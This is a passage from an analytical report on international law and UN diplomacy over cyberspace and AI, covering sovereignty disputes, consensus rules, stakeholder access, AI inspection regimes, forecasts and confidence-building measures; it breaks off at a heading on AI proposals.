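Cuba had the weaker legal case. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), by the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, points out that humanitarian law governs how parties fight, whether or not they were entitled to start. Applying it to cyber operations therefore does not legitimise cyberwar. Very few cyber operations would amount to an armed attack, and the International Court of Justice has held that the rules on self-defence apply whatever the weapon. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state also breaks the law, even if its mistake was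 reasonable.

That last safeguard would not have reassured Cuba much. No neutral body rules on attribution, so a small state wrongly accused of an attack might never get the error corrected. Schmitt and Vihul acknowledge that countries like Cuba are less able to identify attackers, and so to use these rights, but call this irrelevant to whether the rights exist. They are right, but a government deciding which rights to emphasise in a UN report has reason to care who can use them.

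Russia's motives are harder to establish. Its own 2011 draft treaty recognised an "inalienable right to self-defense" against aggression in the information space, provided that the victim could reliably locate the source and responded appropriately, so Russia can hardly have doubted in 2017 that the right existed online. It may have objected because the 2017 draft set no such standard of proof, or because admitting that existing law was adequate would have weakened its case for a treaty. Schmitt and Vihul suggest that the objectors may have wanted to deny the West a legal justification for responding to their operations, or may simply not have wanted the West to write the rules.

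The sixth GGE partly resolved the dispute in 2021. It named humanitarian law and added that recalling its principles did not legitimise or encourage conflict. This almost directly answered the complaint from Cuba, which had no seat on the group. The group still did not name self-defence or countermeasures.

### Can a cyber operation violate sovereignty?

Western states also disagree among themselves about how much existing law forbids. They all accept sovereignty as a general principle, but they disagree on whether it is also a rule that a state can break simply by interfering with computers on another state's territory.

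International law prohibits the use of force and coercive intervention in a state's internal affairs, such as altering the result of an election. The British government is not persuaded that any specific rule protects sovereignty against cyber operations below that level. Jeremy Wright set out this position as attorney general in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* (Wright, 2018), the first speech by a British minister on the subject, and Britain repeated it in 2021 and 2022.

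Most governments that have taken a position disagree. By 2024, Kułaga found, twenty-seven states had published views on sovereignty individually and the African Union's fifty-five members had adopted one jointly. Sovereignty as a rule was the predominant view, but its supporters set very different thresholds. Suppose that a foreign intelligence service copies files from a ministry without damaging anything:

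| Position | What makes a remote operation unlawful | Copying the files |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Coercive intervention or the use of force | Lawful |
| Canada | More than negligible harm, or interference with government functions | Probably lawful |
| France | Any cyberattack on French systems, or any effect on French territory | Probably unlawful |
| African Union | Any unauthorised access by a foreign state | Unlawful |

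The American position is unclear. In 2020, the Defense Department's chief lawyer said that not every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace appeared to break international law. The next year, the United States said that some operations below the level of intervention could be unlawful, but did not say which law they would violate.

Supporters of the British view argue that a rule without a clear threshold would turn many minor intrusions into breaches of international law and put governments under public pressure to retaliate. It would also restrict their own intelligence services. Kułaga replies that non-intervention is at least as vague, since the International Court of Justice has never defined coercion short of force. And if an intrusion breaks no law, the victim has no right to countermeasures. That is awkward for Britain when it accuses China over Volt Typhoon, because malware lying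 dormant in a power grid does not obviously coerce anyone.

China has the opposite problem. Kułaga cites its position paper for the view that unauthorised access alone can violate sovereignty. By that standard, the Volt Typhoon intrusions were unlawful if, as Western governments say, China was behind them. Governments seem to prefer narrow rules for their own operations and broad ones for attacks against them, so a state heavily concerned with both struggles to be consistent.

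This was mainly a debate between Western countries when Chatham House's *Power Politics Could Impede Progress on Responsible Regulation of Cyberspace* appeared in 2019. The African Union's 2024 position changed that and gave the strictest reading the support of more states than any other, although most of those states have not published a view of their own.

### International law in the 2025 report and the 2026 plenary

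International law was arguably the most divisive subject in the second OEWG. Russia told the group in March 2024 that existing norms could not regulate the information space comprehensively and that "the only way to fill the gaps" was to develop new ones, preferably in a universal treaty. Iran agreed, and a year earlier both countries had argued that accountability for peacetime attacks depended on a binding agreement. Most other delegations wanted to discuss how existing law applied to particular cases.

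Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) describes how the text on international law changed over four drafts of the final report. The first draft contained little on humanitarian law, and later edits removed it. In the last version, the chair also removed earlier consensus language reaffirming that international law applies and a reference to a Red Cross resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations in war. The organisation, which campaigns for human rights online, blames Western and like-minded governments for not insisting on the consensus language and fears that its absence leaves an opening for a treaty.

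This probably overstates the legal damage, because the reports of 2013, 2015 and 2021 still stand and omitting the sentence does not repeal it. But states had repeated it for years because repetition strengthened it, and Russia can now point out that they stopped.

Western resistance to a thematic group on international law also left the subject without a group of its own. One draft of the report included such a group, and several governments, mainly African, argued that discussing law there would not commit anyone to a particular outcome, but the next draft left it out. Delegations can still raise law in the plenary and in the first thematic group, but that group draws on all five agenda items, so law has to share time with the other four.

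In 2026, states' positions were still recognisably those of 2017. Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* recorded broad agreement at the March session that existing law applies, and many calls for exercises in which states would work through imagined attacks. In July, the Russian delegation particularly emphasised legally binding agreements, according to NAIIS (2026), a Russian association for international information security that supports the treaty.

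### Sovereignty in Chinese, G77 and American statements on AI

Chinese texts on AI repeat much of the cyber language. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi announced in October 2023, calls on countries to respect one another's sovereignty when supplying AI products. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, much as the 2015 code did for ICTs. China's action plan of July 2025 lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles.

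The ambiguity over whether security includes control of content has also carried over to AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit them from producing material that incites subversion. A Chinese official who endorses "AI safety" may therefore mean preventing models both from helping someone build a weapon and from criticising the Communist Party. Most Western writers on severe AI risks mean only the first.

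The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that usually negotiates together with China, invokes sovereignty mainly to object to dependence on foreign technology. Its Havana declaration of September 2023 rejected technological monopolies and said that states that dominate ICTs should not use their position to hold back the development of others. These governments are more worried about being cut off from chips and models than about foreign inspectors. The EU has a similar worry about American suppliers, which it discusses as "digital sovereignty".

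Since 2025, the United States has invoked sovereignty to oppose international control of AI. In September of that year Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He recommended relying on the "independence and sovereignty of nations". Two months earlier, the administration's AI Action Plan had criticized international bodies for promoting "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". In the cyber talks, it was Russia and China that defended their cultures against foreign texts.

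China supports UN bodies on AI and cites sovereignty to limit what they may discuss, while the United States cites it to keep them from acquiring any authority. American officials are also less interested than China's in controlling foreign content, although a July 2025 order tells federal agencies not to buy models that favour particular ideological positions. The United States does not reject all international verification. The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump proposed to the General Assembly that AI help verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

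Sovereignty framing is thus no longer confined to one camp, if it ever was. Wilton Park's *Sovereignty* (2026), which covers a meeting on cyber regulation, suggests why it spreads so easily. Citizens expect their own government to control regulation that affects national and economic security, so governments tend to "close ranks rather than open up". AI affects both kinds of security. The United States, China and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which referred to respect for national sovereignty. They could agree on the phrase without accepting one another's interpretation of it.

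### Foreign inspectors in a data centre

The phrase would be harder to share in an agreement that required inspections. Suppose a treaty limits the training of very capable models and sets up an agency to check compliance. Its inspectors may enter any large data centre at two days' notice and may examine a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. The agency suspects two developers of exceeding the limit, one in Texas and one in Inner Mongolia.

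The American government would probably object first that the building to be inspected is private property and that the Constitution restricts searches. The company might also be doing classified work there, some inspectors might come from China, and stolen model weights could be worth billions of dollars. The more basic objection would be the one Kratsios made, that no international body should have authority over American AI.

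China would cite its laws on state secrets and data to object to inspections. It would also worry, without saying so, that inspectors might find chips that American export controls were supposed to keep out of the country. It might also expect Western experts to dominate the inspection agency, and would not want them examining how models handle political subjects.

Russia has fewer advanced models to protect, but its draft cyber treaty indicates what kind of verification it would accept. The UN would run the system with respect for "the sovereign equality of States", and the draft's examples are permanent bodies of all the parties and regular review conferences. Under either, an accused government would answer questions in a meeting and would not have to admit inspectors to its facilities.

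To inspect an American-owned data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the agency would in practice need the consent of both the Emirati and American governments. The Emirati government could lawfully admit the inspectors because the building is on its territory. But the model weights would belong to a company under American jurisdiction, and Washington could threaten to withhold further chips if outsiders saw the weights.

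Arms control has answers to several of these objections. Inspectors do not violate the sovereignty of a state that agreed to admit them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States, China and Russia joined in 1997, lets any party request an inspection anywhere on another's territory, and the treaty gives the host no right to refuse. Hosts can reject individual inspectors in advance, though, and American law provides for search warrants. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads under covers that hid their design.

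The details of these precedents are less encouraging. No government has ever requested a "challenge" inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, but the countries with the leading AI developers would more closely resemble the nuclear powers. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection system for biological weapons, partly to protect commercial secrets. Governments also have reason to fear spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government.

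Model weights are harder to inspect than buildings without exposing secrets. During a chemical inspection, the host may cover equipment and log off its computers to protect secrets, but inspectors checking a model would need the computers on. Anyone who copied the weights would also have the model, whereas counting a warhead doesn't give the inspector a warhead. The treaty could let inspectors run agreed tests on the host's own machines and leave with only the results. If they could trust those results, which is a separate technical question, the secrecy objection would be much weaker, but the American objection to international authority would remain.

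Existing practice therefore answers the legal objections fairly well and could probably gain inspectors access to facilities. It helps much less with model weights, or with a government that does not want an outside body to judge it.

### Forecast: inspection rights and sovereignty clauses

There is about a 5 per cent chance that, at the end of 2029, the United States and China will both be party to an AI agreement in force that gives foreign or international inspectors the right to enter data centres or examine model weights, without letting the host government refuse individual requests. Voluntary visits and tests by a country's own institute would not count. The estimate is above zero because a severe AI accident is possible and because both governments once accepted such a right for chemical weapons.

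There is about a 70 per cent chance that the next AI declaration or agreement endorsed by the United States, China and at least sixty other governments will expressly mention national sovereignty. The chance would be higher if summit declarations were longer, since no major government now has a reason to object to the word. If no text with that backing appears by the end of 2028, this forecast will be untested.

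## Consensus and who takes part

Objections based on sovereignty carry weight in the UN cyber talks because the groups decide by consensus. A single government that finds a paragraph intrusive can keep it out of a report, however many others want it. The consensus rule matters more now that every UN member can take part than it did when only fifteen governments took part.

### Consensus, unanimity and majority voting

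Consensus requires that no state formally objects, whereas unanimity requires every participant to vote in favour. Under majority voting in the General Assembly, a text usually needs only more votes for than against.

In November 2026, for example, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia proposed the draft and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant (2026). It passed with the support of about two-fifths of UN members. Under consensus, any of the 57 opponents could have stopped it, and under unanimity so could any state that abstained.

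States can join a consensus reluctantly. In March 2026, Russia complained that the UN's disarmament office had put forward Egriselda López to chair the Global Mechanism without first consulting states. But it accepted her appointment so that the forum could start quickly, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

Governments disagree about how strictly to define consensus. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of the July plenary's opening, records Mexico arguing that consensus means seeking the widest possible support and should not let one state shut outsiders out. Nicaragua, speaking for eight states that included Russia, China and Iran, called consensus the only decision-making rule, for procedure as well as substance. Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational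 Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) warned that treating consensus as unanimity would slow the work and make it less ambitious. The stricter side has the better case on paper, because in March states agreed to apply the General Assembly's rules of procedure but take all decisions by consensus, giving up the vote that the Assembly normally uses to break a deadlock.

A government rarely needs to veto a report in the final meeting. It can tell the chair in advance which paragraph it will not accept, and the chair may cut or soften that paragraph to save the rest. Blocking a whole report alone is politically riskier, since everyone knows whom to blame. Deadlines used to add to that risk. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* argues that the OEWGs produced agreements partly because their mandates were about to expire. In a permanent forum,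 a state can hold out in July knowing that the talks will resume the following year.

### From fifteen experts to 193 delegations

The first GGE, in 2004, had fifteen members, about 8 per cent of the UN's membership. The five permanent members of the Security Council had seats in all six GGEs, which left ten places in the first group for the other 186 UN members. Later groups had up to twenty-five members. From 2019, the OEWGs gave every UN member a seat and the power to block consensus.

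Both open groups reached consensus even though more states could veto the result, whereas the two groups that failed had fifteen and twenty-five members. This suggests that the number of vetoes did not decide the outcome, but two open groups are too few to show that size is harmless, and both had capable chairs. The open groups also agreed on fewer new restraints. A group of twenty wrote the eleven norms, and no open group has added a twelfth. Timing may explain part of this, because the easiest norms already existed by 2019 and relations between the United States and Russia had worsened.

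### Whether a wider membership weakens the text

People who prefer small groups can make the following argument:

1. Only states with offensive cyber capabilities give anything up when they promise restraint. On James Lewis's estimate there are perhaps fifty, about a quarter of the UN.
2. The other states come mainly for something else, such as training, money or a say in the rules.
3. Under consensus, a report has to offer each of these governments enough that none of them objects.
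4. Negotiators therefore spend their time on assistance and general principles, and the restraints stay vague.

The first premise holds for attacks on power grids but less well for norm (c), since attackers can route their traffic through almost any country. The second premise describes developing states' requests fairly, but that isn't enough to support the conclusion. A state without a weapon usually gains when others limit theirs, so it has reason to want a strong text. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia and the United States resisted binding rules that a majority with far less military technology supported. Cuba's refusal in 2017 is a better example for the argument, but Russia and China also refused, so the fifth GGE would have failed even if Cuba had agreed.

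The argument also does not account for the major powers' presence in the small groups. Only twenty states were represented when the experts agreed the 2015 norms, yet they left out restraints on espionage and offensive operations because the major powers would not accept such restraints. Wider membership explains the talks' turn towards capacity-building much better than it explains the weak restraints.

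Supporters of open groups reply that governments have little reason to follow rules that others wrote for them. This matters most for norms that need many participants. A request to stop an attack coming from another country's servers is more likely to succeed if that country's government considers the norm its own. Their argument is weaker for restraint by the major powers. Russia and China had experts in all six GGEs, so being left out cannot explain the operations that other governments attribute to them.

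Developing states gained much from the open format, especially in capacity-building. One of the Global Mechanism's two thematic groups deals only with this, and the final OEWG report also provided for a global roundtable and an online portal. For the July plenary, UNODA (2026) offered sponsored delegates flights, accommodation and a daily allowance, and required them to complete training. Digital Watch reports that 34 of the 68 speakers at one point in the March session were women, many of whom attended through a fellowship programme.

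They have had less success getting money for projects at home, as the proposed UN fund is still not operating. Attendance also does not guarantee influence. EU Cyber Direct points out that if a delegation cannot follow a technical discussion in its working language or staff two groups at once, it is "formally included and practically excluded". In July, Colombia was still asking for simultaneous interpretation in the thematic groups.

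### How states kept outsiders out

Companies, universities and campaign groups have never had a vote in the cyber talks, but many want to attend and speak. Organisations with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council could attend the OEWGs. Others could attend only if no state objected. In the first OEWG, objections kept out the applicants without this status. In the second, Russia blocked twenty-seven organisations in 2022, and Ukraine blocked several Russian ones.

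States revised the accreditation procedure in 2025. Under the new rules, which UNODA publishes, governments should object "judiciously", and accredited organisations get access for a full five-year cycle. A state that objects may explain its reasons to the chair but does not have to. The chair then has up to three months of consultations to persuade the state to withdraw its objection. If the objection stands, only a consensus decision can admit the organisation, so the same state can block it again.

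In the first round under these rules, states blocked 50 of the 92 applicants. Russia alone objected to 43. The EU compared that figure with 70 applicants, apparently leaving out those with consultative status, which makes the share look higher. López consulted all eight objecting states before the July plenary, but none withdrew its objections.

Russia told the plenary that the organisations it had blocked made unfounded accusations about cyberattacks or spread politicised propaganda. Poland answered that this did not describe a research centre at the University of Łódź, and Estonia said that criticising a state was not propaganda. Russia also complained that others had blocked Russian organisations. The EU had published its reasons for objecting to one applicant, Positive Technologies, a Russian security company whose parent group is under EU sanctions.

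The rules allowed Russia to object without giving a reason and set no limit on the number of objections, but 43 objections are hard to reconcile with using the procedure judiciously. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) argues that poorer governments lose the most, because wealthy ones can consult their own companies and pay for their own research. Hakmeh and Kaspar both work for organisations that states blocked, so they have an interest in the matter. However, Kiribati made the same point in the plenary, saying that small states often depend on the partners that had been kept out. Canada listed blocked organisations from Mexico, Brazil, Peru, Panama, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa.

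The exclusion was partial. According to the United Nations transcript, fourteen accredited organisations had asked to speak when the plenary's stakeholder session opened, and López gave each four minutes. They included ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, and an international association of incident response teams. Blocked organisations can still submit papers and hold events alongside the meetings.

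States disagree about whether the procedure for objecting to non-state participants also applies to the thematic groups. Canada, Britain and others say that it covers only formal meetings, and that the groups are informal. China, Russia, Iran and Cuba want the same rules everywhere. China argues that states will not trust recommendations from a group with looser rules, and that such a group would be little more than a workshop. The first meetings in December will show which reading prevails in practice.

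### The dispute over co-facilitators

The co-facilitators of the thematic groups run the discussions and pass recommendations to the plenary. In March, López said she would appoint two for each group, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) records that the EU, the United States, Egypt and others supported this plan and wanted the work to start without delay. Russia, China, Iran and Belarus replied that the appointments needed every state's consent. Iran recalled that an early OEWG draft had let the chair make such appointments, but negotiators had removed that provision. Russia added that an even split would favour developed countries, which make up less than a fifth of the UN, as Digital Watch notes.

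After further consultations, López made the four appointments on 29 June. In July, Nicaragua's group of eight dissociated itself from the procedure and said the procedure set no precedent. Russia refused to recognise the appointments, but the co-facilitators kept preparing for December.

Consensus applies to decisions, so it matters who determines what counts as a decision. López treated the appointments as her own responsibility and did not ask the membership to approve them, so no state could block them. Iran's account of the drafting gives the objectors a reasonable legal case. But if they had won, any one of them could have left the groups with no one to run them and delayed the practical work indefinitely. The March session had already failed to adopt an agenda for the July plenary because of a dispute over the wording of one item.

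### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance avoids these fights mainly by deciding very little. It meets once a year for up to two days, with speeches by senior officials, thematic discussions and a presentation by the scientific panel. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source models and gaps in capacity between countries, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. It does not cover military uses.

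Non-government stakeholders have a larger role in the AI talks than in the cyber talks. The organisers invited them, as well as governments, to help lead the thematic discussions. In their letter of 8 June, the co-chairs reported 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations (United Nations, 2026).

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Other counts range from 2,200 participants, a figure the Estonian co-chair mentioned at an event reported by the Global Network Initiative, to more than 4,200 in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

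The co-chairs released an 18-page summary of the session on 8 September. They wrote it themselves, so no government could veto it and none is committed to it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw views converging, none of which involves a limit on what developers may build: AI's promise for development weighed against its risks, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

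The national statements suggest that a negotiated text would have been hard to agree. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statement by the G77 and China, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. Governments also offered few ideas about where to address risks to peace and security. Of the recurring themes, access to the technology was the most likely to produce commitments. Capacity-building has a similar role in the cyber talks.

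| | Global Mechanism (cyber) | Global Dialogue (AI) |
|---|---|---|
| How it produces a text | All members agree by consensus | The co-chairs write a summary |
| Who can block the text | Any state | No state |
| Access for outsiders | One objection bars an applicant from the plenary | Outsiders can take part and help lead discussions |
| Next meeting | Thematic groups, 7–11 December 2026, New York | 3–4 May 2027, New York |

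The Dialogue's co-chairs for 2027 are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects them to work towards common understandings on priority areas. If governments start negotiating those understandings line by line, they will have to settle who can block a sentence and who may attend the negotiations. The Dialogue may not stay open to outsiders once there is a text to influence.

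Even general support for the Dialogue is now controversial. The Russian draft that divided the Second Committee in November was about supporting the Dialogue and the scientific panel, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). The United States and the EU both objected to the draft.

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel's forty members serve three-year terms and assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects once a year, without prescribing policy. Governments have no power to approve the panel's reports line by line, as they do with the summaries of the UN's climate panel. If the appointments had required consensus, the United States could have blocked them, leaving no panel to report in July.

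The panel presented its first report, which the United Nations calls preliminary, on the opening day of the Dialogue, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. A further annual report is due to inform the 2027 session. The panel avoids policy advice, which protects it from the charge of taking sides but leaves governments the harder task of agreeing on policy. Two states can accept the same finding about biological misuse and still disagree about whether a developer should have to withhold a model.

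### When companies hold the technology

In the cyber talks, diplomats who promised restraint represented governments that had cyber tools and could order their own agencies not to use them. With advanced AI, private developers build the models, run most of the tests and decide what to release. To keep a promise to limit training, a government would first have to impose that limit on companies.

Very few governments could deliver a limit on the most capable AI models, because almost every state, including most rich ones, lacks a leading developer. Wide membership therefore matters less than agreement between the United States and China. If either refuses, the limit will not be effective even with the consent of 190 other states. A state with no developers could use a veto to keep the limit out of a UN text, but this would do little to stop the United States and China from applying it if both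 agreed.

Excluding companies would also harm AI talks more than it harms the cyber talks. Governments have their own intelligence on cyberattacks, but much of the evidence about unreleased AI models exists only inside the companies that train them. Some governments have institutes that test models, but these depend heavily on developers for access. Most delegations in an all-member forum would have neither the companies' evidence nor a testing institute.

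Companies would be less neutral sources of information in AI talks than in cyber talks. A security firm at the cyber talks usually wants fewer attacks on its customers, while an AI developer would be describing risks that could lead to limits on its own products. Mauritius asked in July for safeguards against conflicts of interest among stakeholders in the cyber forum, and the case for them is stronger with AI. Independent researchers could check what developers report, but a government might want to exclude them after they publish something embarrassing about its national champion. Russia's objections to organisations that accuse states of cyberattacks are a fairly close precedent.

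### Forecast: what all states can agree on

There is about a 5 per cent chance that, by the end of 2029, a UN forum open to all member states will adopt by consensus a text asking governments to stop developers from training or releasing AI models above a stated threshold of capability or computing power. A voluntary request would count, but a text passed by majority vote or one that only asked governments to study thresholds would not.

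There is about a 60 per cent chance that by the same date such a forum, or the General Assembly, will have set up, without a vote, a new fund, training programme or support network for AI in developing countries. The cyber record and the first Dialogue would both justify a higher figure. The estimate is lower mainly because the United States has begun to call votes on UN work on AI, and one objection would be enough to prevent consensus.

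## Confidence-building measures

Governments that refuse limits on their cyber tools have still been willing to set up hotlines. These and other confidence-building measures (CBMs) make states less likely to misread one another, but do not limit what they can do.

If an army plans an exercise near a border, a confidence-building measure (CBM) would have its government announce the exercise beforehand, so that the neighbour does not mistake it for an invasion. An arms control treaty might instead cap the number of tanks the army owns, and a norm might hold that it should not attack its neighbour. Rivals accept CBMs more easily than limits because they can keep all their weapons, but CBMs mainly help to avoid wars that nobody wants. If a government intends to attack, CBMs can at best make its preparations harder to disguise.

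### From troop movements to malware

The model for these measures comes from the Cold War. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states, including both superpowers, agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was voluntary. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lengthened the notice to 42 days and lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. It required states to invite observers to exercises of 17,000 troops or more, and allowed a few inspections a year that the host could not refuse.

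These rules reinforced one another. A NATO analyst who saw 20,000 Soviet soldiers moving through East Germany in 1987 could check whether Moscow had announced the movement. If it had, Western officers would be there to watch. An unannounced movement was a warning, and a NATO government could demand an inspection. States did not have to report drills below the threshold.

James Lewis writes for RUSI that the UN expert groups of 2010 and 2013 borrowed their language on confidence-building measures from the Helsinki process and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The Russian chair of the 2010 group had spent much of his career on strategic arms control. Yet the OEWG's final report contains no prior notification, thresholds, numerical ceilings or geographic limits, because nobody could see how to apply them to cyberspace.

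Prior notification is the hardest measure to carry over to cyber operations, because a state that announced a break-in would give the target time to close the hole. It is also hard to decide what a notification threshold should count, since a few people with one stolen password can do more damage than a large unit, and the same access can serve for spying this year and sabotage the next. Observation has a similar problem because an observer who saw a cyber unit's tools could copy them or warn the targets, whereas an officer can watch a tank column without learning how to disable it.

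Lewis suggests that governments exchange rougher indicators instead, such as the size of their cyber forces, their doctrine and, in general terms, their budgets. A rival could learn something about another state's plans from these, but not whether malware is already inside its own power grid. So far, diplomats have adopted little of the Cold War model beyond its hotlines.

### The American–Russian links of 2013

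On 17 June 2013, at a G8 summit in Northern Ireland, Presidents Obama and Putin announced three links:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data on malware that seemed to come from the other's territory.
- Officials could send urgent questions about cyber incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments had agreed to set up in 1987 and which worked around the clock.
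- A direct phone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the United States sent Russia a message through the nuclear centres, their first known use for a cyber incident. Obama had already warned Putin in person, and earlier that month the US government had publicly accused Russia of stealing and leaking Democratic Party emails. NBC News reported that the United States used the message to tell Moscow that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace, and that Washington would hold Russia to it. Russian officials later said that they had replied and were willing to publish the correspondence.

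The message reached the right officials, and the Russians could be sure who had sent it, but whether it changed anything is much less clear. WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen emails until the election. American officials saw no major attack on voting systems on election day, though outsiders cannot tell whether the message had anything to do with that. The two governments had not misunderstood each other. The United States used a channel meant for clearing up misunderstandings to deliver a threat, and the threat's credibility depended on the sanctions behind it.

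### The OSCE's sixteen measures

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has fifty-seven participating states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. They adopted eleven voluntary confidence-building measures for cyberspace on 3 December 2013 and added five on 10 March 2016. Most of the first eleven involve communication between states, such as naming contact points, exchanging views on threats, explaining terminology and consulting one another to prevent tension. The later five include protected communication channels, partnerships with companies and the reporting of software vulnerabilities.

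The OSCE has kept these measures going. Its secretariat told the Global Mechanism's July 2026 plenary that a working group meets four times a year, and that national contacts had held their sixth annual meeting in Vienna the month before. According to the United Nations transcript, twenty-six states have taken charge of promoting nine of the sixteen measures under a scheme called "Adopt a CBM", apparently leaving seven without a sponsor.

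The OSCE is a better test of CBMs than most organisations because its members include open adversaries. Its experience gives little reason to expect CBMs to prevent attacks. In December 2015, two years after Russia and Ukraine had both accepted the first eleven measures, hackers cut power to Ukrainian homes. Consultations would not have helped, since the blackout did not result from a misunderstanding.

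The measures have been more successful as a model for other regional organizations. *Multilateral Cooperation and Confidence-Building in Cyberspace* (Douglas, Hemmelskamp and Muschick, 2026) calls the OSCE a laboratory for cooperative cybersecurity. The Organization of American States has since developed its own cyber CBMs, as has ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, with German support.

### The UN directory

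The UN's main contribution is the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory. The second OEWG agreed on its design in July 2023, and UNODA launched it on 9 May 2024. Each state can list a diplomatic contact, usually in its foreign ministry, and a technical one, usually in its cybersecurity agency. A state attacked from servers in a country it has few ties with can at least look up whom to ask for help.

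More than 115 states had joined by July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025). A year later, Russia put the figure at 125, about two-thirds of UN member states. UNODA regularly sends "ping" messages to check that contacts reply, and held a simulation exercise in March 2025. Canada supported a second exercise in autumn 2026.

It is harder to tell how many of these contacts would answer in an emergency. Russia complained in July of "dead contacts" and wanted states to receive the results of the ping tests. The Dominican Republic, speaking for a group that includes Germany and Australia, also asked for response figures and said that a name on paper was not the same as an official who could respond at any time. South Africa invited states to share success stories about help they had received through the directory, but none of the delegations that spoke on CBMs that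 week described one.

The directory is one of eight voluntary global CBMs. The others include dialogue between states, exchanges of national strategies, seminars, and partnerships with companies. Canada cited its newly published answers to UNIDIR's survey on the UN framework as an example of information sharing. South Africa described the eight measures as "simple steps that member states take every day". None of the measures requires a government to announce an operation or reveal a capability, so states could agree on them without addressing the subjects they disagree about.

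### The dispute over using it

In July 2026, delegations disagreed about what the directory was for. Russia, which says it proposed the directory, presented it as an alternative to "unsubstantiated" political accusations. In its view, a government that suspects Russian hackers should send the technical details to the Russian contact and let specialists deal with them. Russia also complained that some governments, especially those that accuse other states of attacks, ignored its requests for political reasons.

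Germany may have described the same events from the other side. It said its cybersecurity agency had received repeated, identical messages from "a certain state". The agency confirmed receipt and recommended involving a second authority that could deal with the content, but the same messages kept coming. Germany did not name the sender, but Russia is the most likely candidate, given the complaint it had made earlier that morning. Germany and France had already raised concerns about misuse at an earlier OEWG session, according to Digital Watch.

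Britain said that a state might reasonably avoid the directory if an attack was clearly part of a deliberate state-sponsored campaign, and that the directory did not alter a state's right to attribute an attack publicly. South Korea and the Pacific Islands Forum asked others to use the directory in good faith. Kiribati wanted this because every message it receives takes up the time of the small team that defends its networks, according to the United Nations transcript of 22 July.

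Russia wants a standard template for requests, with precise technical data, and a separate agenda item or group to discuss the contact directory by consensus. Singapore would rather let states use the directory flexibly before writing more procedures. A template would make empty requests easier to spot, which could help Germany. But it would also let Russia argue that any state making an accusation without filling it in had skipped a step. Western governments have good reason not to let a voluntary directory become a precondition for attribution.

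### Contacts among friends

Lewis's main criticism is that these measures mostly connect states that were never likely to fight. The Cold War agreements bound two blocs preparing for war against each other, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the leading powers into talking. Most UN members are not potential cyber adversaries, and cyberattacks do not threaten any state's existence. Lewis therefore calls the OEWG's measures largely symbolic, and he thinks all but one of the regional agreements have the same weakness.

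Supporters of confidence-building measures (CBMs) reply that officials need to know one another before a crisis. Tonga gave the best example in July. When attackers hit its health system in 2025, established relationships brought rapid help and later a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. The Dominican Republic, drawing on a ransomware crisis in its region, was more cautious. It said CBMs were tools of preventive diplomacy and not necessarily of real-time response, and that direct technical cooperation between governments had mattered most during the crisis. Still, the earlier measures had built the trust that made outside help acceptable.

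These examples support the view that regular contact helps when a country needs assistance. They do not show that contact restrains an enemy, because Tonga's helpers were already its friends. Lewis is right about this, though the German complaint suggests that his description does not quite fit the directory, which probably connects some adversaries. One result so far has been another argument between them. There is little evidence that CBMs calm cyber crises between rivals, and the 2016 message does not add much. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a crisis that officials defuse quietly may never become public.

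### Proposals for AI

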